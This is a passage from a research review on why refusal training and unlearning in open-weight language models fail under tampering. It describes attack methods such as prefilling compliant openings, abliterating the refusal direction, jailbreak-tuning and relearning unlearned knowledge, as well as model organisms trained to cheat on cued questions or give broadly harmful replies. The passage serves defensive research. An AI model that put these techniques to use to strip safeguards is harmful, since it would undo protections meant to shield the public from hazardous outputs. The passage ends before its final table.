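Training can make the whole answer very unlikely by reducing only the first factor. Suppose it cuts the chance of starting to answer from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the chance of continuing at 0.8. The answer's probability then falls from 0.72 to 0.0008, and fine-tuning has to restore only the chance of starting.

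Refusals in these models depended heavily on a fixed opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The original Llama-2-7B has no safety training, but putting a refusal phrase at the start of its replies reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 per cent to as little as 2.1 per cent, depending on the phrase. Refusal training can therefore achieve most of its effect by teaching a model to produce such an opening.

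To see where the training had acted, the team compared the safety-trained and original models at each position t of a harmful answer y:

D(t) = Σ π_safe(v | x, y before t) × ln [π_safe(v | x, y before t) ÷ π_original(v | x, y before t)].

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and D(t) is zero where the two models make identical predictions. In both Llama and Gemma, D(t) was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The safety-trained Llama's behaviour was consistent with this pattern. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time, rising to 57.0 per cent with 40 tokens. No weights changed in this test, so the model must already have had the ability.

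The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first tokens of the answers, and the model's predictions for those tokens then changed most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

An experiment that changed the training loss gives more direct evidence. The new loss kept the probabilities of the first five tokens from moving far, while leaving later tokens fairly free. After training on harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent under ordinary training, and Gemma did so 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 per cent. Both models could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. The restriction protects a model only while the developer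 controls the training, because anyone with the weights can leave it out.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trace the problem to how developers teach refusal. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalized. In both cases, the model gets little training in what to do once it has started a harmful answer.

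Most of the evidence for this account comes from two small, older model families, and the pattern depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training that makes harmful text less likely throughout a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as standard preference training did.

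Models may also still recognise harm late in a reply, even when they carry on with it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers with the marker that normally opens a model's turn, and read the activations at that point. The signal that the text was harmful became clearer the further the answer had gone. The models therefore seem to have had the information needed to refuse, but were not using it to stop.

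Shallow training helps to explain why refusals disappear within a few updates, but fine-tuning can also remove deeper refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. When they then supplied 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it harmfully only 4.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the model's refusals, although the deeper training lowered the rate of harmful answers in several cases.

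### Measuring 21 open models

The studies so far used different models, test questions and training settings. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models under the same conditions. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had tried to make resistant to tampering.

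The team applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Six fine-tuned it on harmful material in various forms, two fine-tuned it on harmless text, and the ninth adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model without changing its weights. For each model and fine-tuning method, the team ran 40 trials with different settings, using a search procedure to look for the most harmful result. The ninth method required too much computation to repeat this way, so the team ran it with fixed settings.

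Harmfulness scores came from StrongREJECT, a published set of harmful requests with a grading scheme. A language model judges whether each reply is a refusal and, if not, rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8,

where refusal is 1 if the model declines and 0 if it answers. A refusal therefore scores 0, an answer rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75, and one rated 5 on both scores 1.

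Training that maximises this score can make the model much less capable. When the researchers did not limit this loss, the most harmful setting for one kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59 to 18 per cent, where guessing would give about 10. Such a model may produce confident, detailed answers that are of little use. The main results therefore count only trials in which the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its original MMLU-Pro score, which for Qwen3-8B means scoring at least about 53 per cent.

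Even with this cap, every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. Among models of 7 and 8 billion parameters without added defences, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective method on average was a type of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful requests worded like a jailbreak. It had the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82. Harmless training data also raised the scores, but by much less.

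A high final score doesn't always mean that tampering made a large difference. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90 but had already scored 0.64 before tampering. The exact scores also depend on the grader. Averaged over the malicious methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with the main grader and 0.76 with a second one. The comparisons between model families were the same with both graders.

One of those comparisons is between base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant and usually includes its safety training. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were somewhat less harmful after tampering than their base versions. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness averaged 0.76 over the malicious methods, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama-3 family, the post-trained models were usually more harmful than their base versions, especially at 1 billion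 parameters.

The score's components help explain this difference. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B still refused 15 per cent of requests, compared with 9 per cent for its base version, and its answers were slightly less specific and convincing. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models both refused 10 per cent, but the post-trained one wrote slightly better answers. Llama's post-training seems to have improved its ability to follow instructions, and this improvement survived the tampering. The Llama base models had often continued the text of a request instead of answering it, and tampering only partly corrected this. A low score can therefore reflect worse answers rather than more refusals. The smallest models scored lower for much the same reason. After tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused about as often as Qwen3-8B-Base, but its answers were worse.

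Hossain and colleagues also tried two larger models, with 30 trials for each method. Fine-tuning an adapter on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Jailbreak-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, almost the same as the smaller model's 0.89. The team calls these results preliminary because it tried only one or two methods on each model, but they show no sign that refusals become harder to remove as models grow.

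### Willing but unable

StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it would work. The cap on MMLU-Pro losses rules out badly damaged models, but that benchmark tests general knowledge and reasoning rather than the skills needed to cause harm. To find out what a tampered model can do, an evaluator has to remove its refusals and then test those skills directly.

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested removing refusals from the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which imitated an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a seven-figure computing budget. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning tools to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought the refusal rate close to zero while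 preserving the model's scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

Both factors affected the biology results. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it always refused. The tuned model did better than the human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. Much of that gain must have come from the change in willingness, because the released model's score did not reflect anything it knew. The team also gave the model extra training in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because it had fallen furthest behind experts on this task in early tests. It improved but still did not reach their level.

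The hacking tests separate willingness from skill even more clearly, because the original model never refused the tasks, so any improvement had to come from greater skill. Training on 264 hacking puzzles raised the score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where the model had to chain many steps together, it solved nothing without hints. It often managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor extra attempts at choosing each step improved results by more than four percentage points.

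Overall, the tuned model was weaker than o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model in the comparison. In external biology tests, it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model, with web browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in either field. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

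These scores are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. The findings apply to a model from August 2025, and the researchers warn that even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

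OpenAI had also filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the model's original training data. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend more on world knowledge than on reasoning, so training the model on the missing documents might add more capability than their reinforcement learning did.

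## Recovering knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. It takes far less compute than retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted documents.

### Two ways to unlearn

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The forget set contains material the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set contains material it should keep, such as ordinary web pages.

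Gradient difference changes what the model predicts. It minimises

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set).

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the forget texts become less probable, while the second term preserves the model's performance on other text. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Because the loss −ln p has no upper limit, the first term can keep falling for as long as training continues, and if α is too small, the model also loses its ability to write coherent text.

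Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the activations instead. It fixes a random direction u and trains a few layers to minimise

mean of ‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × mean of ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set.

Here h stands for the activations of the model in training, h₀ for those of the original model on the same text, and c is a constant. On text about hazardous biology, the first term pushes the model's activations towards one meaningless point, so the later layers get little usable information. The second term keeps the activations on other text close to those of the original model.

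Neither formula measures whether a fact is still stored in the weights. A model can score well on both by learning to recognise hazardous biology and respond to it badly, much as a password-locked model does when the password is missing.

### Scoring on WMDP-Bio

The usual test for this kind of unlearning is WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written, four-option questions about dual-use biology and laboratory techniques. The questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A successfully unlearned model should score about 25 per cent, the same as random guessing.

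A model can raise its score on this multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent. They therefore also used a version that leaves out questions other models could guess from the options alone, and another in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

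A low score is also worthless if the model can no longer do anything else. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, combined the two concerns in one number:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio score − 0.25).

Half of the general ability measure comes from MT-Bench, which rates long written answers, and the other half from two multiple-choice tests. The unlearning score is 0 for the original model and 1 for perfect unlearning without side effects. RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.06, so its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45, or 0.84.

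### Sixty-five unlearned models

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each. With one publicly released model, this made 65. Apart from gradient difference and RMU, the methods were:

- RMU + LAT, which adds attacks on the activations to RMU's training
- RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise
- ELM, which trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject
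- representation rerouting, another name for circuit-breaking
- PB&J, which projects activations so as to harm performance on the forget set and little else
- TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning.

The team attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model, two by altering its activations, one by deleting its least important weights, and three by fine-tuning. The table shows the checkpoint with the best unlearning score for each method. The recovered fraction is calculated using 0.70 as the unsuppressed score.

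| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Recovered fraction | MT-Bench (original 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% | 0.76 |
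| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% | 0.78 |

The tampering column gives the best result from any of the six kinds of tampering, of which fine-tuning was especially effective. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its model often struggled to write fluently, so it had few useful capabilities left to protect. Prompt attacks failed to recover most of the knowledge that remained in the models. The best prompt attack gained two points against representation rerouting, which had the best unlearning score, while the best tampering attack gained 40.

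Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, although some of their runs used 25 or 50 steps, so that limit does not cover every result. A single update on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised scores on WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous knowledge, by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Each passage had at most 512 tokens, for a total of at most about 33,000.

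*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports the same weakness in a newer method. None of the methods tested withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. But adding the same unlearning update to the weights again after fine-tuning still lowered the WMDP-Bio score, even in models trained directly on the forget set. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could therefore add the update again after each job, but it couldn't do this to a copy of the weights held by someone else.

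### Fine-tuning as a forecast of prompt attacks

Tampering is also useful for testing models whose weights will stay private. No evaluator can try every prompt, so Che and colleagues asked whether tampering could indicate how well an unknown prompt attack might work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed another prompt attack, whose details most of the team did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

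A score after fine-tuning is therefore a reasonably conservative estimate of what prompts could bring out. Fine-tuning also took less compute, needing a few dozen passes through the model at most, while the most compute-intensive prompt search needed up to 25,600.

Predicting which models are most vulnerable to prompts is harder. The success of two forms of tampering, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, correlated fairly well with the success of prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a prediction based on other prompt attacks raised its correlation with the worst case from 0.77 to 0.83. But success on WMDP-Bio poorly predicted success on a different biology test from the Institute. All 65 models also descend from one 8-billion-parameter model.

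### Recovered facts or re-taught facts

The biology papers used for fine-tuning may have taught the model the answers rather than recovered them. The single fine-tuning step on harmless passages makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to separate the two explanations. They define removal strictly. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning removes the date, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be zero, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the correct answer.

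Nobody can directly measure whether unlearned facts remain in a large model's weights, so the researchers use facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. They randomly divide the facts into two sets, T and V, unlearn both, then fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. Knowing when a treaty was signed doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated earthquake, so any facts in V that come back must already have been in the weights.

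Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Their unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers. For each dataset, they then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They wrote the facts as plain prose for unlearning but as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

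Whenever unlearning had left other abilities largely intact, retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88 per cent of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio is higher than the recovered fraction because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 65 per cent and the unlearned model reaches 57, the ratio is 88 per cent, but the unlearned model has regained only 32 of the 40 points above chance, or 80 per cent. Even so, most of the knowledge remained. More aggressive unlearning did not help much. On the dates, even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained knowledge to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered the forgotten dates.

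The exception was a set of random birthdays for invented people, which the team first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the ratio was below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after training on T, so little of the knowledge seems to have survived. RMU failed even on this dataset. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to erase. Testing unlearning on facts taught this way may therefore make the methods look more effective than they are.

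The test can also miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger built a difficult case by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers. They then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent. But they warn that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, training on some facts might not expose the rest. The test can't be used for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

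### Private data that resurfaces

Another way to rule out re-teaching is to give the same training to a model that never had the information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sleeping Secrets*, using names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails. They trained a small model, GPT-2 Medium, on 3,000 name-and-address pairs, then continued training it on Wikipedia text until it could give only 42 of 100 target addresses. After they fine-tuned an adapter on 50 of the model's own guesses, without supplying any real addresses themselves, the model could give 63.

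The same adapter did not improve recall in a matched model whose training had left out the 100 targets. That model gave 13 correct addresses both before and after, presumably because some addresses are easy to work out from a name. In another control, recall still rose to 57 even though the guesses contained no target addresses and concerned people who appeared nowhere in the data.

These controls are good evidence that the gain depended on earlier exposure. They are less conclusive about how much an unexposed model could gain, because the team trained an adapter only for the exposed model.

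The models in this study lost the addresses through ordinary further training, not unlearning. When Li, Chen and colleagues used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the data to be forgotten as examples of bad answers, recall barely recovered. It stayed at 32 per cent in the more heavily unlearned model and rose from 71.0 to 71.3 per cent in the other. Recall of random pairings of names and addresses did not recover either, although in an earlier version of the experiment the model had once recalled 95 per cent of them.

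A model's own guesses are weak training data, so this result does not show that NPO erased the addresses. In the earlier version, training on guesses raised the score for addresses from outside the company only from 46 to 47 per cent. Training on real pairs raised the same model's score to 81 per cent, so most of what the first attack missed was still recoverable.

### Unlearning methods built to last

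Some methods published in 2026 resist fine-tuning much better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) first examined why earlier methods fail. They broke a model's activations on the forget set into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and are shared by many texts. Unlearning mainly moved the activations along these components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that movement.

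A simplified model of training gives the share recovered along component k after T steps as roughly

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. If c σₖ² is 0.3 for a dominant component, ten steps recover 95 per cent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, they recover 3 per cent. As with the gate in a password-locked model, the effects of separate training examples add up along a shared component, but along the minor ones they largely cancel.

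Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning would change the minor ones instead. They evaluated this on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's test. Their best results combine this step with two earlier techniques, a loss that pushes a layer's outputs away from their original direction and a method called CIR that filters the training gradients in a similar way. Each cell below gives the percentage score after unlearning and then after retraining on the independent facts.

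| Test | Original | RMU | Earlier techniques alone | With the new step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

On WMDP-Bio, the recovered fraction falls from 62 per cent with RMU to 9 per cent with the full combination. Unlike with TAR, the model also stays useful, scoring 64.5 on MMLU compared with 65.1 originally. Much of the improvement comes from the earlier techniques, since adding only the new step to RMU left the WMDP-Bio score at 48.7 after retraining. Small choices also matter. When the team removed the dominant components but not the average activation, the score rebounded from 16.6 to 35.4.

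The choice of attack is a bigger concern. The main results rely on retraining with independent facts, and Deeb and Roger warned that this attack can fail when a method hides each fact separately. Xiao and colleagues' method may do this, since they describe the minor components as carrying what is specific to each sample. The attack's failure therefore doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

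The choice of attack can determine whether a model appears robust. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some models seemed robust when the attacker trained them only on retained material, but they reproduced most of the forgotten content when the attacker could also train them on forgotten material. The second attack is stronger partly because it can re-teach the content, so a high score after it is also ambiguous.

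*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with a model that never saw the forget set. One version of its method, based on NPO, stayed close to that model throughout fine-tuning, as it should if the knowledge was really removed. But the fine-tuning used only a tenth of the forgotten data, and a larger attack might have revealed a difference.

### Models that never learned the facts

O'Brien and colleagues worked on a larger scale to build models that were never trained on hazardous biology. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or data filtered to remove documents likely to contain such material. The stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

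The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas fine-tuning undid the unlearning in most of Che and colleagues' models within a few dozen steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit-breaking but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. One would expect these differences if fine-tuning revives knowledge that unlearned models still hold but has to teach it to filtered models.

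O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

Smaller studies find a narrower gap between filtering and unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), overcoming the removal of whole medical documents from the training data of a model with 1.8 billion parameters took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Overcoming the removal of individual medical tokens took 13 times as many. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents. Their model, with about a billion parameters, then needed just 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Applying RMU after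 filtering raised this to 150,000 tokens, and periodically training the model throughout pretraining to predict medical text badly raised it to 2.1 million.

That is a twentyfold improvement on filtering, but still only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text. The difference from O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens is probably due largely to the measure. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts.

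A more direct challenge came in October 2026, when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information does not guarantee slow learning. A model's attention mechanism multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves every output the same, but changes how far each set of weights effectively moves in a training step. Two models can therefore give identical answers and contain identical information, but learn at different speeds.

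The team fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

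Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions, and it could make the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once the effect of rescaling is taken into account. Their evidence is strongest against treating slow recovery as proof that knowledge is missing, because the unfiltered model had been trained on the full data and still learned slowly after rescaling.

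The evidence is weaker on whether filtering removed anything. Accuracy on the training questions can rise through memorisation. On unseen questions, the rescaled filtered model remained six points behind, but that gap is uncertain because there were only three runs, with a spread of about five points. Some of the gain on unseen questions could also come from learning tricks such as choosing the longest answer. The attack ran for far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000, and the mathematical argument about step sizes covers only plain gradient descent, so the result may not carry over to other optimisers.

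## Training a model so that suppression survives fine-tuning

Refusal training and unlearning control how a model behaves with the weights the developer releases. To survive fine-tuning, suppression must also hold at the weights an attacker reaches by training further. The developer therefore faces a problem with two levels:

choose θ to minimise the maximum, over all A in 𝒜, of harm(A(θ)), subject to ability(θ) ≥ u.

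Here A is one attack, such as 200 training steps on a particular dataset, and A(θ) is the set of weights it produces. 𝒜 contains every attack the attacker is able to run, and u is the lowest level of ordinary ability the developer will accept. The attacker's inner problem is to find the most damaging attack on the released weights, and the developer's outer problem is to find weights on which even that attack does little damage.

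Without the condition on ability, a model that can't write a coherent sentence would fully meet the goal. The TAR model in Che and colleagues' unlearning tests was nearly that incoherent.

### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues try to solve the two-level problem directly with TAR (tampering attack resistance). *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the method. In each round, TAR copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for several steps, and measures how strongly the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. It then adjusts the original weights to strengthen that preference. A second loss preserves the model's predictions on harmless text and keeps its activations on that text close to their original values.

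TAR is claimed to make refusals persist after harmful fine-tuning. Papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. According to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues, the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when outside researchers tested them.

Hossain and colleagues' comparison of tampering attacks included the TAR model that its developers had released. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

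The team also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet harmfulness after an attack still averaged at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

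Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune such models at all. They tested two defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions, so a step that makes harmful answers more likely should make the model worse at everything else.

Neither attack used gradients. Prefilling supplies the first words of a compliant reply, and abliteration removes a direction associated with refusal from the model's activations. The table shows the percentage of BeaverTails test requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered harmfully.

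| Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |

TAR did much better than SEAM here, but its results varied between test sets. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, abliteration succeeded against TAR 62 per cent of the time. On a third set, HarmBench, the paper reports both 33 and 77 per cent for what appears to be the same test, so TAR's resistance there is unclear.

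These attacks matter for the two-level problem because someone who has the weights can choose any method in 𝒜, though they don't disprove a claim limited to fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also propose adding abliteration to the attacks simulated in training. This addition lowered the success rates of both attacks and their combination by 10 to 20 per cent.

### Longer simulated attacks

TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update to the defended weights, so long simulations soon become too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, offers a way round this. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then uses the same δ for 1,000 defensive updates, which minimise

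½ × (loss on safe answers at θ + δ) + ½ × (loss on safe answers at θ).

The first term in PATCHER's loss trains the model to refuse after a simulated attack, and the second trains it to keep refusing when no attack has happened. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the updated model and repeats the process, for a total of 15 rounds.

The paper gives a mathematical reason to lengthen the simulation. Suppose the real attack takes T_test steps and the simulated one takes T_train, which is no larger. For a small learning rate η, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

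η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)].

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the attack loss and the safety loss can change, and G limits the ratio of the gradients' sizes. A longer simulation shrinks the second term but not the first. Reusing δ for *k* updates adds a term proportional to η²k, which is small if η is small and *k* is moderate. The argument assumes plain gradient descent and a defender who simulates the attack with the attacker's own data.

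The experiments support the basic idea. In the main test, the attacker trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. PATCHER gave little protection when its simulated attacks lasted 50 steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. With 300-step simulated attacks, the attacked model gave harmful answers to 18.2 per cent of AdvBench requests, compared with 56.0 per cent after ordinary safety training.

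TAR did worst, giving harmful answers 91.2 per cent of the time, but the team had cut its training to 250 outer updates to match the other methods' budgets. A fairer comparison used the released TAR model, which is based on Llama-3-8B. After the same attack, that model gave harmful answers 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.7 per cent for ordinary safety training and 56.4 per cent for PATCHER.

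The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends heavily on which language model grades the answers. Across three sets of requests, the main grader classed an average of 21 per cent of the small model's answers as harmful with PATCHER and 51 per cent with ordinary safety training. Four other graders also ranked PATCHER first in the same comparison, but by only three to six points.

PATCHER was also less effective against some changes to the attacker's training set-up. The overall rate of harmful answers was 4.0 per cent with the Muon optimiser and 44.9 per cent with RMSProp. The rate exceeded 40 per cent when the attacker trained on preferences between harmful answers and refusals, and 60 per cent when the attacker used an adapter with a learning rate five times the default. The researchers suggest adding more learning rates, optimisers and losses to the simulated attacks. These attacks all use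 fine-tuning, so they don't show whether PATCHER would withstand abliteration.

### Practising recovery from bad answers

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026), He, Jiang and colleagues considered a developer who has found a bad behaviour and wants it to stay suppressed through later training. They built two model organisms from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

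The first model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. The team trained it on 2,000 questions, 80 per cent of which came with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher had chosen E. The cheating rate, which is how often a cue changed a correct answer to the wrong one it pointed to, was 26.1 per cent in the original model and 70.3 per cent in the organism.

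The second organism misbehaves much more broadly. After the team trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it also gave harmful replies to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. The team collected 100 replies to each of eight open-ended questions, and 29.5 per cent of them were misaligned.

The team then tried to suppress both behaviours. For the cheating model, it used 1,000 further questions that contained misleading cues, each paired with honest reasoning and a correct answer. The broad behaviour had no cue to target, so the team used 500 general safety prompts with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

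The PEARL method builds on the finding that refusal training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. It saves bad answers from the model organism, cuts each at a random point within its first 256 tokens, and has the model continue from there. The model also answers the same prompts from the beginning. For the cheating task, a continuation gets a reward of +1 if it reaches the correct option and −1 if it reaches the planted option. For the broad behaviour, a language model scores how well aligned the continuation is.

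PEARL trains the model with GRPO and treats each starting point as a separate group. This keeps the easy cases, in which the model starts afresh and already behaves well, from outweighing the harder ones, in which it continues from a bad opening. Only the continuation contributes to the update, so the model doesn't learn to write the bad opening.

The team tested whether the suppression lasted by retraining the suppressed models on either the data that had produced the bad behaviour or 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. The table shows the percentage rates of cheating or misalignment. For the broad behaviour, GRPO and PEARL began with a short stage of ordinary fine-tuning.

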